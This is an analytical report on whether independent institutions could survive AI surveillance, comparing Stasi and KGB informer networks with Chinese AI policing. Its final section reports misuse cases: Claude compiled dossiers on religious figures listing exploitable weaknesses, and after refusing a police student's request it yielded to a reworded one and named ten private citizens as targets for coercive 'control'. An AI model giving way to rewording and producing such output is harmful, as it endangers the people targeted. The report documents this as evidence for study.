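# Could independent institutions survive AI surveillance? The evidence from Soviet-bloc churches, unions and samizdat

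## Communist party-states, independent institutions and what survival means

From the late 1940s until 1989, communist parties governed Eastern Europe with the help of large secret police forces. The police relied heavily on informers, who lived ordinary lives while secretly reporting on the people around them. Even so, some Catholic parishes, unofficial trade unions and circles of readers who typed out forbidden books for one another chose their own leaders and set their own aims, in some cases for decades. The dictatorships of the last century needed people to carry out surveillance. AI may be removing that limit, which is why people ask whether institutions like these could survive it.

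Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they need humans to carry out their orders, and humans often refuse at some point. An autocracy that used AI instead would not have that limit. It could also read and understand most electronic communication, and perhaps list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never show it.

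AI can strengthen surveillance by compiling lists of people, and coercion by supplying machines that never refuse orders, but these gains need not arrive at the same time. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) accepts that AI helps autocrats watch people but doubts that it gives them more force, because they still depend on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also rejects the common assumption that AI simply favours autocracies.

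Independent institutions under communism survived partly because human surveillance was lax, but some worked under their members' own names and were known to the police. Their history therefore bears on what happens when a state can see almost everything, and on whether AI monitoring (the use of AI systems to identify people, link records, read communications and rank targets for a state) could produce lock-in, a state of affairs so hard to reverse that it lasts indefinitely. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), published on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, holds that AI surveillance has no real historical precursor and that even East Germany's network of human spies looks archaic beside it. This seems right as a description of the technology. In The American Conservative's *Soviet Censorship*, a Soviet émigré recalls that the family assumed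 the police left many letters from America unopened and only skimmed the rest. Censors also let cryptic books through because they missed the point or were on the writer's side. AI monitoring would probably leave much less slack of this kind.

### The party-state

In a party-state, one party controls the government, the courts, the police, the economy and the legal associations. The communist party was supposed to keep the state in check on society's behalf. Instead, according to the Czech philosopher Ladislav Hejdánek (1988) in *Parallel Polis, or An Independent Society in Central and Eastern Europe*, the state bureaucracy grew and merged with a new party bureaucracy, until any social control over the state was an illusion.

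In *The Power of the Powerless*, the playwright Václav Havel (1978) pointed out that state ownership made the party-state the sole employer. This gave it power over everyone's daily life, including the means to punish people without arresting them. Havel also stressed that these states formed a bloc, so a crisis that would have toppled an isolated government could end with the armies of other communist countries invading.

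Anyone who wanted to start an organisation therefore faced a landlord, an employer, a printer and a judge who all answered to the same party. In Hejdánek's account, an activity was "independent" if nobody above had prompted it, no office had approved it and no functionary answered for it to the party or the state. Since no office was responsible for such a group, the only officials who dealt with it were the police. He adds that nobody took the word literally, because no group is independent of everything, and one always has to say whom it is independent of. In this report, an independent institution is a lasting organisation that picks its own leaders and sets its own aims without the ruling party's consent. It can still pay rent to the state and obey most of its laws.

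### From terror to warnings, 1945–1991

By the end of the war in 1945, the Soviet army had occupied most of Eastern Europe, and by 1949 communist parties held power from East Germany to Bulgaria. The early years were the most violent. In Czechoslovakia, where the party took over in February 1948, the party's own records list almost 27,000 people convicted of "anti-state crimes" by 1952, according to *Classification of crimes committed between 1948 and 1989* (2011). Senior party members were also victims, and the trial of the general secretary, Rudolf Slánský, ended with the execution of eleven prominent communists. The Czech National Archives (2021) count 248 political executions between 1948 and 1960, and none later. The total is disputed, with the news site Aktuálně.cz reporting rival counts of 227 and 262, but most accounts agree that the executions ended in 1960.

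Stalin died in 1953, and in 1956 his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced his terror. The softening that followed was uneven. Hungary's rulers hanged Imre Nagy, prime minister during the 1956 uprising, two years after Soviet troops had crushed it. Over a longer span the direction is clear enough, at least in the Soviet Union. A KGB report of 31 October 1975, which the Bukovsky Archive (2018) has published, compares the years 1959–1966 with 1967–1974:

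| Criminal punishments in the Soviet Union | 1959–1966 | 1967–1974 |
|---|---|---|
| All crimes against the state | 8,664 | 4,879 |
| Treason | 1,467 | 773 |
| Anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda | 2,103 | 729 |

The KGB gave much of the credit to "prophylactic" work, which in practice often meant calling people in for a talk and warning them. The figures probably overstate its success, because a table of state crimes would not include dissidents convicted of ordinary crimes. KGB Documents, a website on the Soviet security files, describes how officials who claimed to have no political prisoners charged dissidents with theft or embezzlement.

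Unrest still broke out repeatedly. *The Power of the Powerless* lists East Germany in 1953, Hungary, Poland and the Soviet Union in 1956, Czechoslovakia and Poland in 1968, and Poland again in 1970 and 1976. But Havel thought an armed revolt was hopeless. He wrote that the state's surveillance system had "no equal in history" and that the state would most likely destroy a revolt before it could act. He expected the rest of society, absorbed in earning and spending, to side against the rebels. His main objection to violence was moral, but the practical argument also favoured working openly and appealing to the law.

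The communist governments made that easier by accepting human rights obligations in the Helsinki Accords of 1975. Charter 77, a Czechoslovak group that pressed the government to meet those obligations, appeared in 1977, and the Polish trade union Solidarity in 1980. The party-states of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991.

### Churches, unions, samizdat and the parallel polis

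Churches were older than the regimes and had a reason to bring people together every week. Trade unions existed everywhere, but the legal ones belonged to the party, so anyone who wanted an independent union had to build it from scratch on the factory floor. Samizdat, Russian for self-publishing, was writing that readers copied and passed on without the censor's permission. The American Conservative puts its Soviet readership at only about 200,000 people, though these supposedly included every important cultural figure.

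The three overlapped. Zbigniew Bujak, a Solidarity activist at the Ursus factory near Warsaw, recalled that Havel's essay arrived there in 1979, when the organisers had seen no results, their workmates thought they were crazy and they had begun to doubt the effort. He said the essay kept them going.

In 1978 the Czech mathematician and Christian philosopher Václav Benda named the common idea the "parallel polis", after the Greek word for a city and its community of citizens. In a passage quoted in *Civil Society and Art/Theory Producers as Parallel Polis* (Colombi, 2020), he started from the view that most of the structures that matter to public life either work badly or do harm. He proposed that people join forces to gradually build parallel structures that could make up for what was missing, "to a limited degree at least", and that they use and humanise the official ones where they could.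 Something similar already existed in culture, where Ivan Jirous had been promoting a "second culture", at first mainly among nonconformist rock musicians. Benda wanted to extend it to information, teaching, trade unions, foreign contacts and, more tentatively, an economy.

Havel took up the idea of the parallel polis but added that nobody could live in it full time. Its members shopped in state shops, used state money and obeyed state laws, and he thought it could exist only while "a thousand different relationships" tied them to official society. He did not regret this, because he thought retreating into a ghetto would betray the purpose. But every such tie gave the authorities a way to find or put pressure on someone. These ties seem more important now, because most of their modern equivalents leave a digital record that a machine can link to the others.

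Havel also expected no lasting truce between the parallel polis and the official one. Benda was less definite, and Colombi criticises him for never settling whether the parallel structures should coexist with the official ones, cooperate with them, confront them or withdraw. This vagueness was useful because it let liberals, reform socialists and rock musicians who wanted nothing to do with politics support the same programme, but it also left unclear what would count as success.

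### Three meanings of survival

An institution survives in the weakest sense if it continues to exist, with members who meet. In a stronger sense, it survives only if it stays independent, with its own leaders and aims. In the most demanding sense, it must be able to challenge the regime, meaning that it can make the rulers give up something they would rather keep. Benda, Šimecka and colleagues (1988), in *Central and East European Social Research*, use "challenge" more loosely, treating independent activity of any kind as a challenge to total control. That usage is reasonable up to a point, but it includes groups, such as book clubs, that may have no power to force concessions from the state.

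An institution can exist without being independent. In some Polish communities the secret police won over the parish priest, who then spied on local people and recruited more informers. A count of surviving churches would still include those parishes. Independence can also be lost without any spies. Havel describes how reform-minded communists in the 1960s took up unofficial cultural work and brought it into official institutions, where it lost some of its originality and credibility. He still thought this was basically good, because it opened up new space.

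Charter 77 shows that a group can be independent and have very little power. It grew from about 250 signatories to around 2,000 by 1989, according to Colombi. Its method was to cite the government's own law, in particular the statute that had brought two international human rights covenants into force. Hejdánek, a former Charter spokesman, admitted in 1988 that no law had changed to fit the covenants and that nobody had won a court case by citing the statute. Some newer laws flatly contradicted it. He also maintained that things unthinkable before 1977 had become possible, and that officials had to some extent got used to them. This was a gain, but mostly in how much room people had to be independent. Within two years the regime was gone and several signatories held high office. How much the Charter contributed to this is uncertain, and Havel himself had called the dissidents' influence "far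 from the most important" factor in political change.

These distinctions matter for AI because a state that can monitor institutions well may have no reason to close them. An open church is useful to the police if they know who attends. A country could have many churches, unions and literary magazines without any of them being independent.

### Forgotten failures and restrained regimes

Most people who draw lessons from this history rely on famous cases, such as Solidarity, the Polish Church or Charter 77. Groups that the police broke up in their first month are not commemorated, so they are easily overlooked. *On the Cold War Front* (Tomek, 2009) reports that in the early years the Czechoslovak police caught about 4,000 couriers, organisers and helpers who had taken part in intelligence operations. About 250 couriers received long prison sentences, and 19 were executed. These people worked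 in espionage, so they are a poor stand-in for parishes or unions, but their cases show that human informers and paper files were sometimes enough to uncover secret networks.

The record also misses groups that survived quietly. Nobody can now say how many people in the Soviet Union belonged to banned congregations or handed on samizdat, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *The Stalinist void*, and the KGB itself never arrived at a final figure. Historians can estimate how many people were punished: some 200 to 300 believers were imprisoned in an average year, and tens of thousands were warned. Leaving out quiet survivors makes survival look harder than it was, while forgetting failed groups makes it look easier. Calculating a survival rate requires the number of groups that tried and the number that lasted, and both are missing for most of this history. The record can therefore show that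 survival was possible and how particular groups managed it, but not how likely it was.

Even a complete list of groups would not separate what the police could see from what the rulers were willing to do about it. The signatories of Charter 77 published their names, so the police did not need informers to find them. In 1952 a list like that could have led to executions, but in 1977 it led to interrogations, lost jobs and prison. We can therefore learn almost nothing about weak surveillance from the Charter's survival, but a fair amount about how a group fares against police who know its members and do not kill them.

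The later rulers held back for political reasons more than technological ones. Havel thought the system could no longer run on open brutality and had come to depend on the appearance of legality. He had often seen police officers and judges become anxious to follow the rules when they faced an experienced Chartist and some publicity, and he believed this slowed them down, though the police still arrested him in May 1979. According to KGB Documents, the Soviet authorities also wanted to avoid public campaigns that would discredit them. A government without these concerns could have used the same files to do much more harm.

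Surveillance and violence affect each other. If the KGB was right that its warnings worked, police who know enough to step in early need fewer prisons, and better surveillance might reduce both bloodshed and opposition. Amodei fears the opposite, that AI will make violence easier by removing the need for people who might refuse to commit it. Evidence from the communist period cannot settle which is right, because no ruler combined Stalin's readiness to kill with a machine that could read everyone's mail. Some rulers killed freely with crude surveillance, and later ones watched closely and killed much less.

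## How many people the secret police needed to watch a society

Whether AI could replace the secret police's human watchers depends partly on how many there were and what they did. East Germany offers the best evidence because its secret police, the Ministry for State Security (MfS, or Stasi), was exceptionally large and much of its paperwork survives. On 31 October 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees, one for every 180 inhabitants, according to the historian Jens Gieseke in *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel, 2015), a reader published by the Stasi archive. Gieseke thinks it was probably the largest secret security service in the world relative to population. It also had about 189,000 informers, or one for roughly every 90 citizens, according to *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, from Germany's federal archive (Bundesarchiv).

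### From candidate to case file

Most informer reports started with something a case officer wanted to know. Case officers were the full-time employees who recruited, met and directed informers. An officer who wanted information about a factory or a student congregation looked for someone who already belonged to it.

*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) describes recruitment as driven almost entirely by what the police wanted, with officers generally turning away people who volunteered. The historian Bernd Florath explains in Münkel's reader that the Stasi distrusted the motives of people who denounced others on their own initiative, and that their tips were not always reliable.

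More basically, good candidates were scarce because people who disliked the party did not confide in the convinced communists who made reliable informers. The Stasi therefore preferred people whose loyalty was less obvious, but never found enough of them. About half of all informers belonged to the ruling party, compared with 18.5 percent of adults.

The ministry's own directive on informers, *Richtlinie 1/58* (1958), lists the next steps in order: investigate the candidate, prepare the approach, recruit, report on the recruitment, register the informer and open the files. The Stasi investigated candidates secretly, using the same methods it used on suspects. When officers made their approach, they might appeal to conviction, offer help with a career, or present informing as a way to correct an abuse that angered the candidate. If they knew of misconduct by the candidate, they might also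 ask for cooperation as a way of making amends. Outright blackmail was unusual because informers recruited that way had often proved unreliable. A new informer normally wrote out a pledge and chose a cover name, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection of documents.

After that, the two met regularly, usually in a safe flat. The case officer heard the report, tried to overcome any scruples the informer still had and set the next task. On 20 June 1989, for example, an officer met an East German state archivist with the cover name "Zentrum", who was due to meet a director of the West German federal archive. The officer's report, published by the Stasi-Mediathek, includes a plan for that encounter.

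Officers also had to record how far they trusted a source. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, a 1988 order required the foreign intelligence branch to include a form with every item it passed on, giving the date, the case officer, the source's cover name and reliability, the type of material and the recipients.

One case could draw on several informers, which let officers compare their accounts. The Bundesarchiv has published a case file from Erfurt, code-named "Inspirator", that covers activity in the church and a Protestant student congregation. It contains reports from three informers, "Karl-Heinz", "Erika" and "Schütze", and from officers who watched the suspects directly. It also includes a report to the party, an assessment of the case, a plan for disrupting the group from within, a closing report and a decision to archive. The informers required separate paperwork, including appraisals,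 a plan for the future use of "Schütze" and a bonus for "Karl-Heinz". This one investigation therefore involved at least four sets of records, and much of the work was managing the informers.

### Letters, telephones and hidden microphones

Informers could explain what a remark meant and who had influence in a group, but they could also forget, embellish or lie. Technical surveillance captured people's own words and revealed contacts that no informer knew about.

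Stasi employees checked passing mail against large boards of names and addresses, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. They recorded who wrote to whom in an alphabetical card index and completed the entries from the police register of residents. Somebody had to read every envelope and write every card. Couriers took selected letters to a Stasi building, where staff steamed them open, copied them, searched them for valuables and then resealed or kept them. The card index was probably as useful as the letters, since even a dull letter showed that two people knew each other.

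Department 26 was responsible for tapping telephones and also installed room bugs. By the end of 1989 it employed more than 400 people in Berlin and about 600 in the districts, according to Schmole's *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*. The telecommunications experts who dismantled the system after the Wall fell estimated that more than a thousand informers had worked in the East German telephone service.

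In the 1960s, listeners wore headphones and took notes by hand. When they used tape, they often had to replay it several times to separate anything useful from family gossip. Later machines started recording automatically when someone lifted the receiver. Staff no longer had to wait for calls, but they still had to listen to them, and tape was so scarce that they transcribed the recordings to reuse it.

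Schmole found a report on one day's work in October 1978 that shows how little most calls yielded. An evaluation unit listened to 14 lines between East and West Berlin, recorded 783 calls and produced 189 transcripts. From the calls it extracted 92 reports on moods and opinions and 33 pieces of information it considered operationally important, about one for every 24 calls. The important items included one planned escape, four applications to emigrate that the Stasi considered unlawful and eight contacts that interested it. Ordinary local calls would presumably have yielded even less, since calls to the West were what the Stasi worried about.

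Bugs took more effort for each person watched. Technicians hid them in hotels, prisons, homes and offices, and each installation needed lengthy secret preparation, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. On 1 April 1983, five officers went to a single private flat in East Berlin to prepare it for bugging.

### Counting the staff

The Stasi had about 16,000 employees in 1956 and grew fastest between 1968 and 1982. Gieseke links this growth to better relations with the West, which brought visiting relatives, foreign correspondents and pen friends into the country, all of whom the party wanted to watch. From 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, could add only a few more posts because the state was running out of money, so human surveillance had a financial limit even in the country most devoted to it.

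The other party-states employed far fewer officers for their size. According to Gieseke, the Soviet KGB had one employee for almost 600 people. By commonly cited estimates for the late 1980s, Czechoslovakia had one for somewhat under 900, and Poland one for more than 1,500. On these figures, East Germany had about three times as many secret police per head as the Soviet Union and more than eight times as many as Poland. Large parts of Poland had no resident secret police. In Upper Silesia, only 49 of 297 municipalities had even one officer at any time between 1945 and 1989.

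These ratios compare payrolls, though, and the Stasi's payroll included passport controllers, an armed guard regiment and the shop assistants on the estate where the party leaders lived. From the 1960s on, only a fairly small part of the staff dealt with dissidents, critical writers or churches. The gap in the number of people watching the opposition may therefore have been smaller than the gap in total staff.

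### Counting the informers

The number of informers is less certain than the number of staff. According to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), the estimate for 1989 was 174,000 until the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised it to 189,000. He also estimated that about 620,000 people had informed for the Stasi at some point. Lichter and colleagues give 142,000 for the 1980s, or 0.84 percent of the population, probably because they leave out some of the less formal helpers.

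Much of the disagreement is about who counts. Florath gives these approximate numbers for the main groups in the last years of the regime:

| Type of informer | Main task | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| General informers | Report on their workplace or other assigned area | 90,000 |
| Openly loyal helpers | Support the Stasi in firms and institutions | 33,000 |
| Keepers of safe flats, addresses and telephones | Provide places and channels for secret contact | 30,000 |
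| Experts | Give specialist opinions, carry out special tasks | 7,000 |
| Lead informers | Instruct other informers | 4,500 |
| Informers in contact with "the enemy" | Infiltrate and disrupt suspect groups | Under 4,000 |

The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk questioned whether the safe-flat keepers and the openly loyal helpers belong in the total. Full-time officers rented many of the safe flats themselves under false identities, so the files on those flats did not represent additional informers. Many of the loyal helpers were managers or officials who told the Stasi little beyond what they would have told it officially. Without these two groups, the total in the table falls to about 105,000 people, or roughly two-thirds of one percent of the population.

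The Stasi archive tested this criticism on its own files. BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) describes a search of 872 safe-flat files, of which 502 were complete enough to use. In 49 percent of the usable files, no civilian had been recruited for the purpose. Of the 257 cases with a real recruit, 71 had also supplied reports, and only 33 of the 71 included information about individuals. The archive warned that officers may have selectively destroyed files on real recruits in 1989, which would make the 49 percent too high. Researchers also read the files of all 144 loyal helpers in the county of Nordhausen. Thirteen files contained no reports and 51 dealt only with work, but 43 helpers had reported on people or events from their free time.

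The archive kept both groups in the total because each contained many people who had secretly worked with the police. This seems defensible for a count of collaborators, but Kowalczuk's lower figure is better for estimating how many people were actively watching others. Even that figure is probably too high, because the statistics included many registered informers who did nothing and whose files lay untouched in officers' cabinets for long periods. BStU considered this one of the biggest flaws in the statistics.

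Informers were also spread unevenly. The Stasi had 209 county offices and seven more inside important firms and research institutions, such as the Zeiss works in Jena and the technical university in Dresden (Bundesarchiv 2026). Lichter and colleagues counted only informers who actively spied, and found that their share of a county's population ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 percent. More than a quarter of the variation came from differences between districts, whose Stasi chiefs had a good deal of freedom. Some of these differences reflected the local economy or opposition, but historians also mention the zeal of the officers in charge, so a person's chance of being watched depended partly on who ran the local office.

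### The hours behind the network

A simple calculation shows how much work it took to run the informers. It rests on four assumptions:

- The country has 16 million people, and 1 percent of them inform, which gives 160,000 informers.
- Each informer meets an officer once a month.
- Each meeting takes three officer-hours, including preparation, travel and writing up.
- A full-time officer works 160 hours a month.

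The meetings then take 480,000 hours a month, the work of 3,000 full-time officers. That doesn't include the time needed to compare the reports, decide what they mean or act on them.

The population and the 1 percent figure are close to the historical record, but the meeting times are illustrative. With Kowalczuk's narrower group of about 105,000 informers, the same schedule would require about 2,000 officers. With 189,000 informers, two meetings a month and six hours per meeting, about 14,000 officers would be needed. Lead informers would have reduced the officers' workload by taking some of the meetings. Recruitment would have required only about 800 more full-time officers in an average year, if 620,000 people were recruited over 40 years and each took 100 officer-hours to vet and win over.

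Even the highest of these estimates is only about 15 percent of the Stasi's staff. Informers did most of the watching for little or no pay, in places where they would have been anyway. If each of the 160,000 informers spent ten hours a month on it, they supplied as much labour as 10,000 full-time employees.

Without informers, the Stasi could have watched only a small fraction of the population. Keeping one officer outside one person's door around the clock takes 720 hours in a 30-day month, the work of four and a half full-time officers. If all 91,000 Stasi employees had done nothing else, they could have watched about 20,000 people, a little over 0.1 percent of the population. Listening to one hour of conversation a day from every East German would have taken three million full-time listeners. The Stasi could closely monitor anyone it chose, but not everyone at once, so it had to decide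 in advance who was worth the effort.

### Were the files too large to use?

According to the Wikipedia article *Stasi Records Agency*, the archive holds 111 kilometres of files, and the Stasi kept files on about 5.6 million people. In cases like "Inspirator", the Stasi could use its files to support a plan against a particular group, although figures like these have encouraged the view that it had more paper than it could handle. The 111 kilometres built up over four decades and amount to only about 1.2 metres of shelf for each full-time employee in 1989. BStU's *About the Archives* notes that many of the documents archivists later threw away were duplicates. An officer with a suspect's name had to find only the right cards and folders, not read the whole archive.

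A better version of the overload claim, supported by the untouched informer files and the repeated replaying of tapes, is that the Stasi collected more than it could analyse. Paper indexes also suit some questions better than others. An alphabetical index of correspondents makes it easy to find who wrote to a known dissident, but finding a group of people nobody yet suspects would mean comparing thousands of cards. The Stasi began testing computer programs to sift telephone traffic in 1969, but people still did much of the work.

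Overload was not the main cause of the Stasi's most famous failures, though. The Stasi gave the party no warning of the national uprising of June 1953, which grew out of strikes over higher work quotas, because it had failed to collect the information. Its informer network was still small. In the Frankfurt/Oder region, the network had 533 informers in 1952 and 4,977 at its peak in 1985.

The party misunderstood the uprising. It insisted that Western agents had organised it and ordered the Stasi to find them. Ernst Wollweber, who took over the Stasi that summer, repeatedly had to admit that it could not. More files would not have helped, because Western agents had not organised the uprising. The Stasi then began reporting to the leadership on nearly everything, from railway accidents and pub brawls to jokes about the party leader. Florath argues that a state without open debate cannot get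 reliable information, because people hide what they really think. Political scientists use the term preference falsification for publicly professing views one does not hold because the truth is dangerous. Informers were supposed to get around this by listening in private, but half of them belonged to the party that people were hiding their views from.

By 1989 the Stasi knew the organised opposition well. On 1 June it told the party leaders that there were about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members, including a hard core of about 60. Its report of 9 September on why so many people were leaving the country listed ordinary grievances such as shortages, poor services and restrictions on travel, which suggests that its staff could find useful information in the files. Its forecasts were worse. On 31 August Mielke asked senior officers whether another uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was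 about to break out, and the head of the Gera district assured him that it was not. Most of the people who marched that autumn belonged to no opposition group, and many had probably not yet decided to march, so informers could have reported little about their intentions.

The Stasi also failed to act on much of what it did know. Gieseke notes that in the 1980s it could no longer treat opponents as harshly as before, because the leadership feared for the country's image. The historian Helge Heidemeyer, also writing in Münkel's reader, adds that the Stasi could not change course without specific instructions from the party. In late 1989, the party leadership was unwilling to order mass violence, and the Stasi's heavily armed staff did not resist the opening of the Berlin Wall or the crowds who occupied their offices.

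## How AI replaces the people who watch

The Stasi paid people to read envelopes, keep card indexes, listen to tapes and work out what it all meant. Software can now do at least part of each job. It is harder to establish how much of this work police forces have handed over to software, and most of the evidence comes from China.

### Six stages of monitoring

Collecting information needs little AI. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 700 million, one for every two citizens, and says the country has more mobile phones than people. These devices replace the officer outside the door and the technicians who hid microphones. The Stasi needed five officers to prepare one flat for bugging, but today the flat would probably already contain several microphones in devices the residents had brought home.

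A recording is of little use until somebody knows who is in it. The Stasi relied on officers who had learned a suspect's face or voice. Recognition software turns a face or voice into a list of numbers, which is similar for any two recordings of the same person, and searches a database for the closest match. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) examined Chinese government purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong and found that local police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment, including AI tools for biometric identification. The study drew on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), so it is strong evidence of what the police bought, though not of how well the equipment works.

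Card-index clerks used to link records. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13* describes an unsecured police dashboard, found by The New York Times, that was apparently built for officials in the Chinese city of Zhangjiakou. It had nearly 12,000 entries, many of them on foreigners, and combined passport details, phone numbers, addresses, relationships, financial data and camera footage. Much of this linking is ordinary database work, and the obstacles to it are partly bureaucratic. netaskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters* describes a push since 2017 to make China's "notoriously fragmented" provincial police bureaus consolidate their data. Weber notes that police software often still does not work with the software of other services in the same city.

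Language models have made the biggest difference to reading and translating, which until recently only people could do well. They can replace eavesdroppers, typists and translators. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report published on 10 September 2026 about abuse of the company's Claude models, describes a commercial vendor that gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned each poster's location, demographic group and political leanings, with confidence ratings. Another user, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, had Claude write to people in Syria and translate their replies as they arrived.

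Models can also search video. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that local authorities in China are adding vision and language models to millions of old cameras, which lets officers find footage by typing a description. The newspaper relied on interviews and "more than a dozen" procurement documents, according to OODA Loop's *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*. The sample is small for such a large country, but official tenders are better evidence than a manufacturer's brochure.

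Somebody then has to decide who deserves attention. At the Stasi, the units that sifted telephone recordings did this. A model can score every item, although the criteria may be crude. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a system invented at a university in Chongqing to rate petitioners, people who ask the authorities to right a wrong. Petitioners count as high risk if they post inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, have had no steady work for over a year, or have not left home for a week. It is unclear whether the police will use the system.

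Case officers also planned what to do about a suspect, as in the "Inspirator" case. Software can now draft such plans and, in some places, carry out decisions. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can act as well as advise, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang to try it first. According to Weber, people there still set the goals and approve crucial decisions.

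### Xinjiang's police platform

The best-documented earlier case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police in Xinjiang, China, began to set up in 2016. According to Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (2018), its data sources included cameras, some with facial recognition, in places the police considered sensitive, such as supermarkets and schools.

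Officials collected much of the other information with a phone app. Human Rights Watch obtained the app and hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer it for *China's Algorithms of Repression*. Officials had to collect data from "everyone in every household", down to the colour of a person's car and their height in centimetres, and the platform linked it all to the person's national identity number. The platform also tracked phones, identity cards and vehicles, and monitored electricity use.

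The platform then flagged behavior it treated as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, consuming too much electricity or leaving one's home area without permission. The app listed 51 suspicious network tools, including WhatsApp. It also prompted officers to investigate people whose relatives had a new phone number or links abroad. An official followed up each alert and reported back, and other officials went through the resulting lists to decide whom to detain. By estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible, the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps, out of 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the region.

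This system saved very little labour. It needed officials to gather the data, investigate the alerts and make the arrests, and it probably gave them more work by producing more alerts. It came closest to replacing supervisors, since the app assigned tasks to junior officials and scored how well they completed them. It is also doubtful how much of the system was AI, since a rule about excessive electricity use needs only a threshold. Yang (2019) reported in *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs* that AI helped to enter data, for example through facial recognition, but found no evidence that it did more.

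Recent descriptions make the platform sound more automated. In Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an analyst from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) explains that the platform turns data from cameras, phone scanners and informants into risk scores, and that police detain people for patterns in their behaviour rather than particular crimes. The platform still uses informants, though. ASPI's *The Party's AI* (2025) argues that AI is making China's control system a "precision instrument". In Xinjiang, at least, earlier evidence suggests otherwise. Human Rights Watch found that the criteria were so broad that they caught people for everyday, lawful behaviour.

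### How much China still relied on informers

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance depends less on facial recognition than on the Communist Party's ability to recruit helpers. In an interview (Cheung, *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, 2024), he estimated that the country had as many as 15 million informers, or about 1 percent of the population. That is close to the Stasi's one informer for every 90 citizens, although the two counts define informers differently. He also estimated that the authorities kept about 1 percent of the population on blacklists.

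Most Chinese informers seem to report to local party bodies, and only about 3 percent of what they supply concerns dissidents and other supposed enemies. The rest is about what is going on in society more generally. The police run their own, more secret informers, whose work Pei reconstructed from a police gazette in Shaanxi province:

| Task of police informers in Shaanxi | Approximate share |
|---|---|
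| Infiltrate suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches | 10% |
| Watch places such as libraries, stations and shopping malls | 40% |
| Pass on whatever they have heard | 50% |

One provincial gazette is weak evidence about the whole country, but this breakdown suggests where AI could save the most labour. Cameras can do the same job as informers who watch a railway station. Software that reads messages can collect some of what the third group picks up. The informers inside dissident groups and churches are the hardest to replace. They were a small minority in East Germany too, where fewer than 4,000 of the Stasi's 189,000 informers were assigned to infiltrate suspect groups. A state could therefore dismiss most of its informers and keep the ones that independent institutions have most reason to fear.

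Pei did his research before language models were widely used in police work, so he may underestimate what technology can now do. In a 2025 reply, Weber agreed that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door. But he argued that language models were already taking over the work of officers in command centres, and he expected robots to take over some of the work on the streets.

The patents that China Media Project collected suggest that, at least for now, AI is meant to make each human watcher more useful. Many describe systems that rely on "grid workers", paid local staff who each watch over an assigned neighbourhood, or grid, and report problems through a phone app. By Pei's account, a typical grid has about 1,000 people. Huawei has filed a patent for software that works out exactly where a grid worker took a photograph, and other institutions want to predict unrest from the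 workers' reports. None of the patents shows that China has begun to employ fewer watchers.

### Security services that used Claude

Anthropic can see what its customers ask for, so it has unusually direct evidence of how security services use language models. Between January and July 2026, it found and banned users in several countries who were building or running surveillance systems.

The operator of one group of accounts in China used Claude to compile files on religious figures across Asia, including Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The operator gave Claude source material in several languages and a template. Each file had to cover the person's activities related to China, any scandals, and "grab handles", meaning weaknesses that officials could exploit.

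Anthropic wrote in its overview of the surveillance cases that this unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. Axios repeated the claim in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. If true, this is the most striking example so far of AI replacing intelligence staff. But Anthropic's detailed account of the case gives neither the earlier number of staff nor a monthly total. It describes one operator doing work that would otherwise have needed a team, so the safer conclusion is that one person could do the work of several.

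Three other accounts appeared to belong to people connected with local police and state security in China. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude to monitor public sentiment, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and asked for the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It then wrote a manual so that colleagues could do the same.

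The third user, a police academy student, asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the student reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The measures included stopping people before they could submit petitions, monitoring their movements and summoning them for coercive "talks". The KGB's warnings worked in much the same way, but an officer had to choose whom to warn.

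Not every operation saved much labour. A contractor that probably worked for Chinese government clients had Claude process 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and turn them into official briefings, work that one or two employees could have done.

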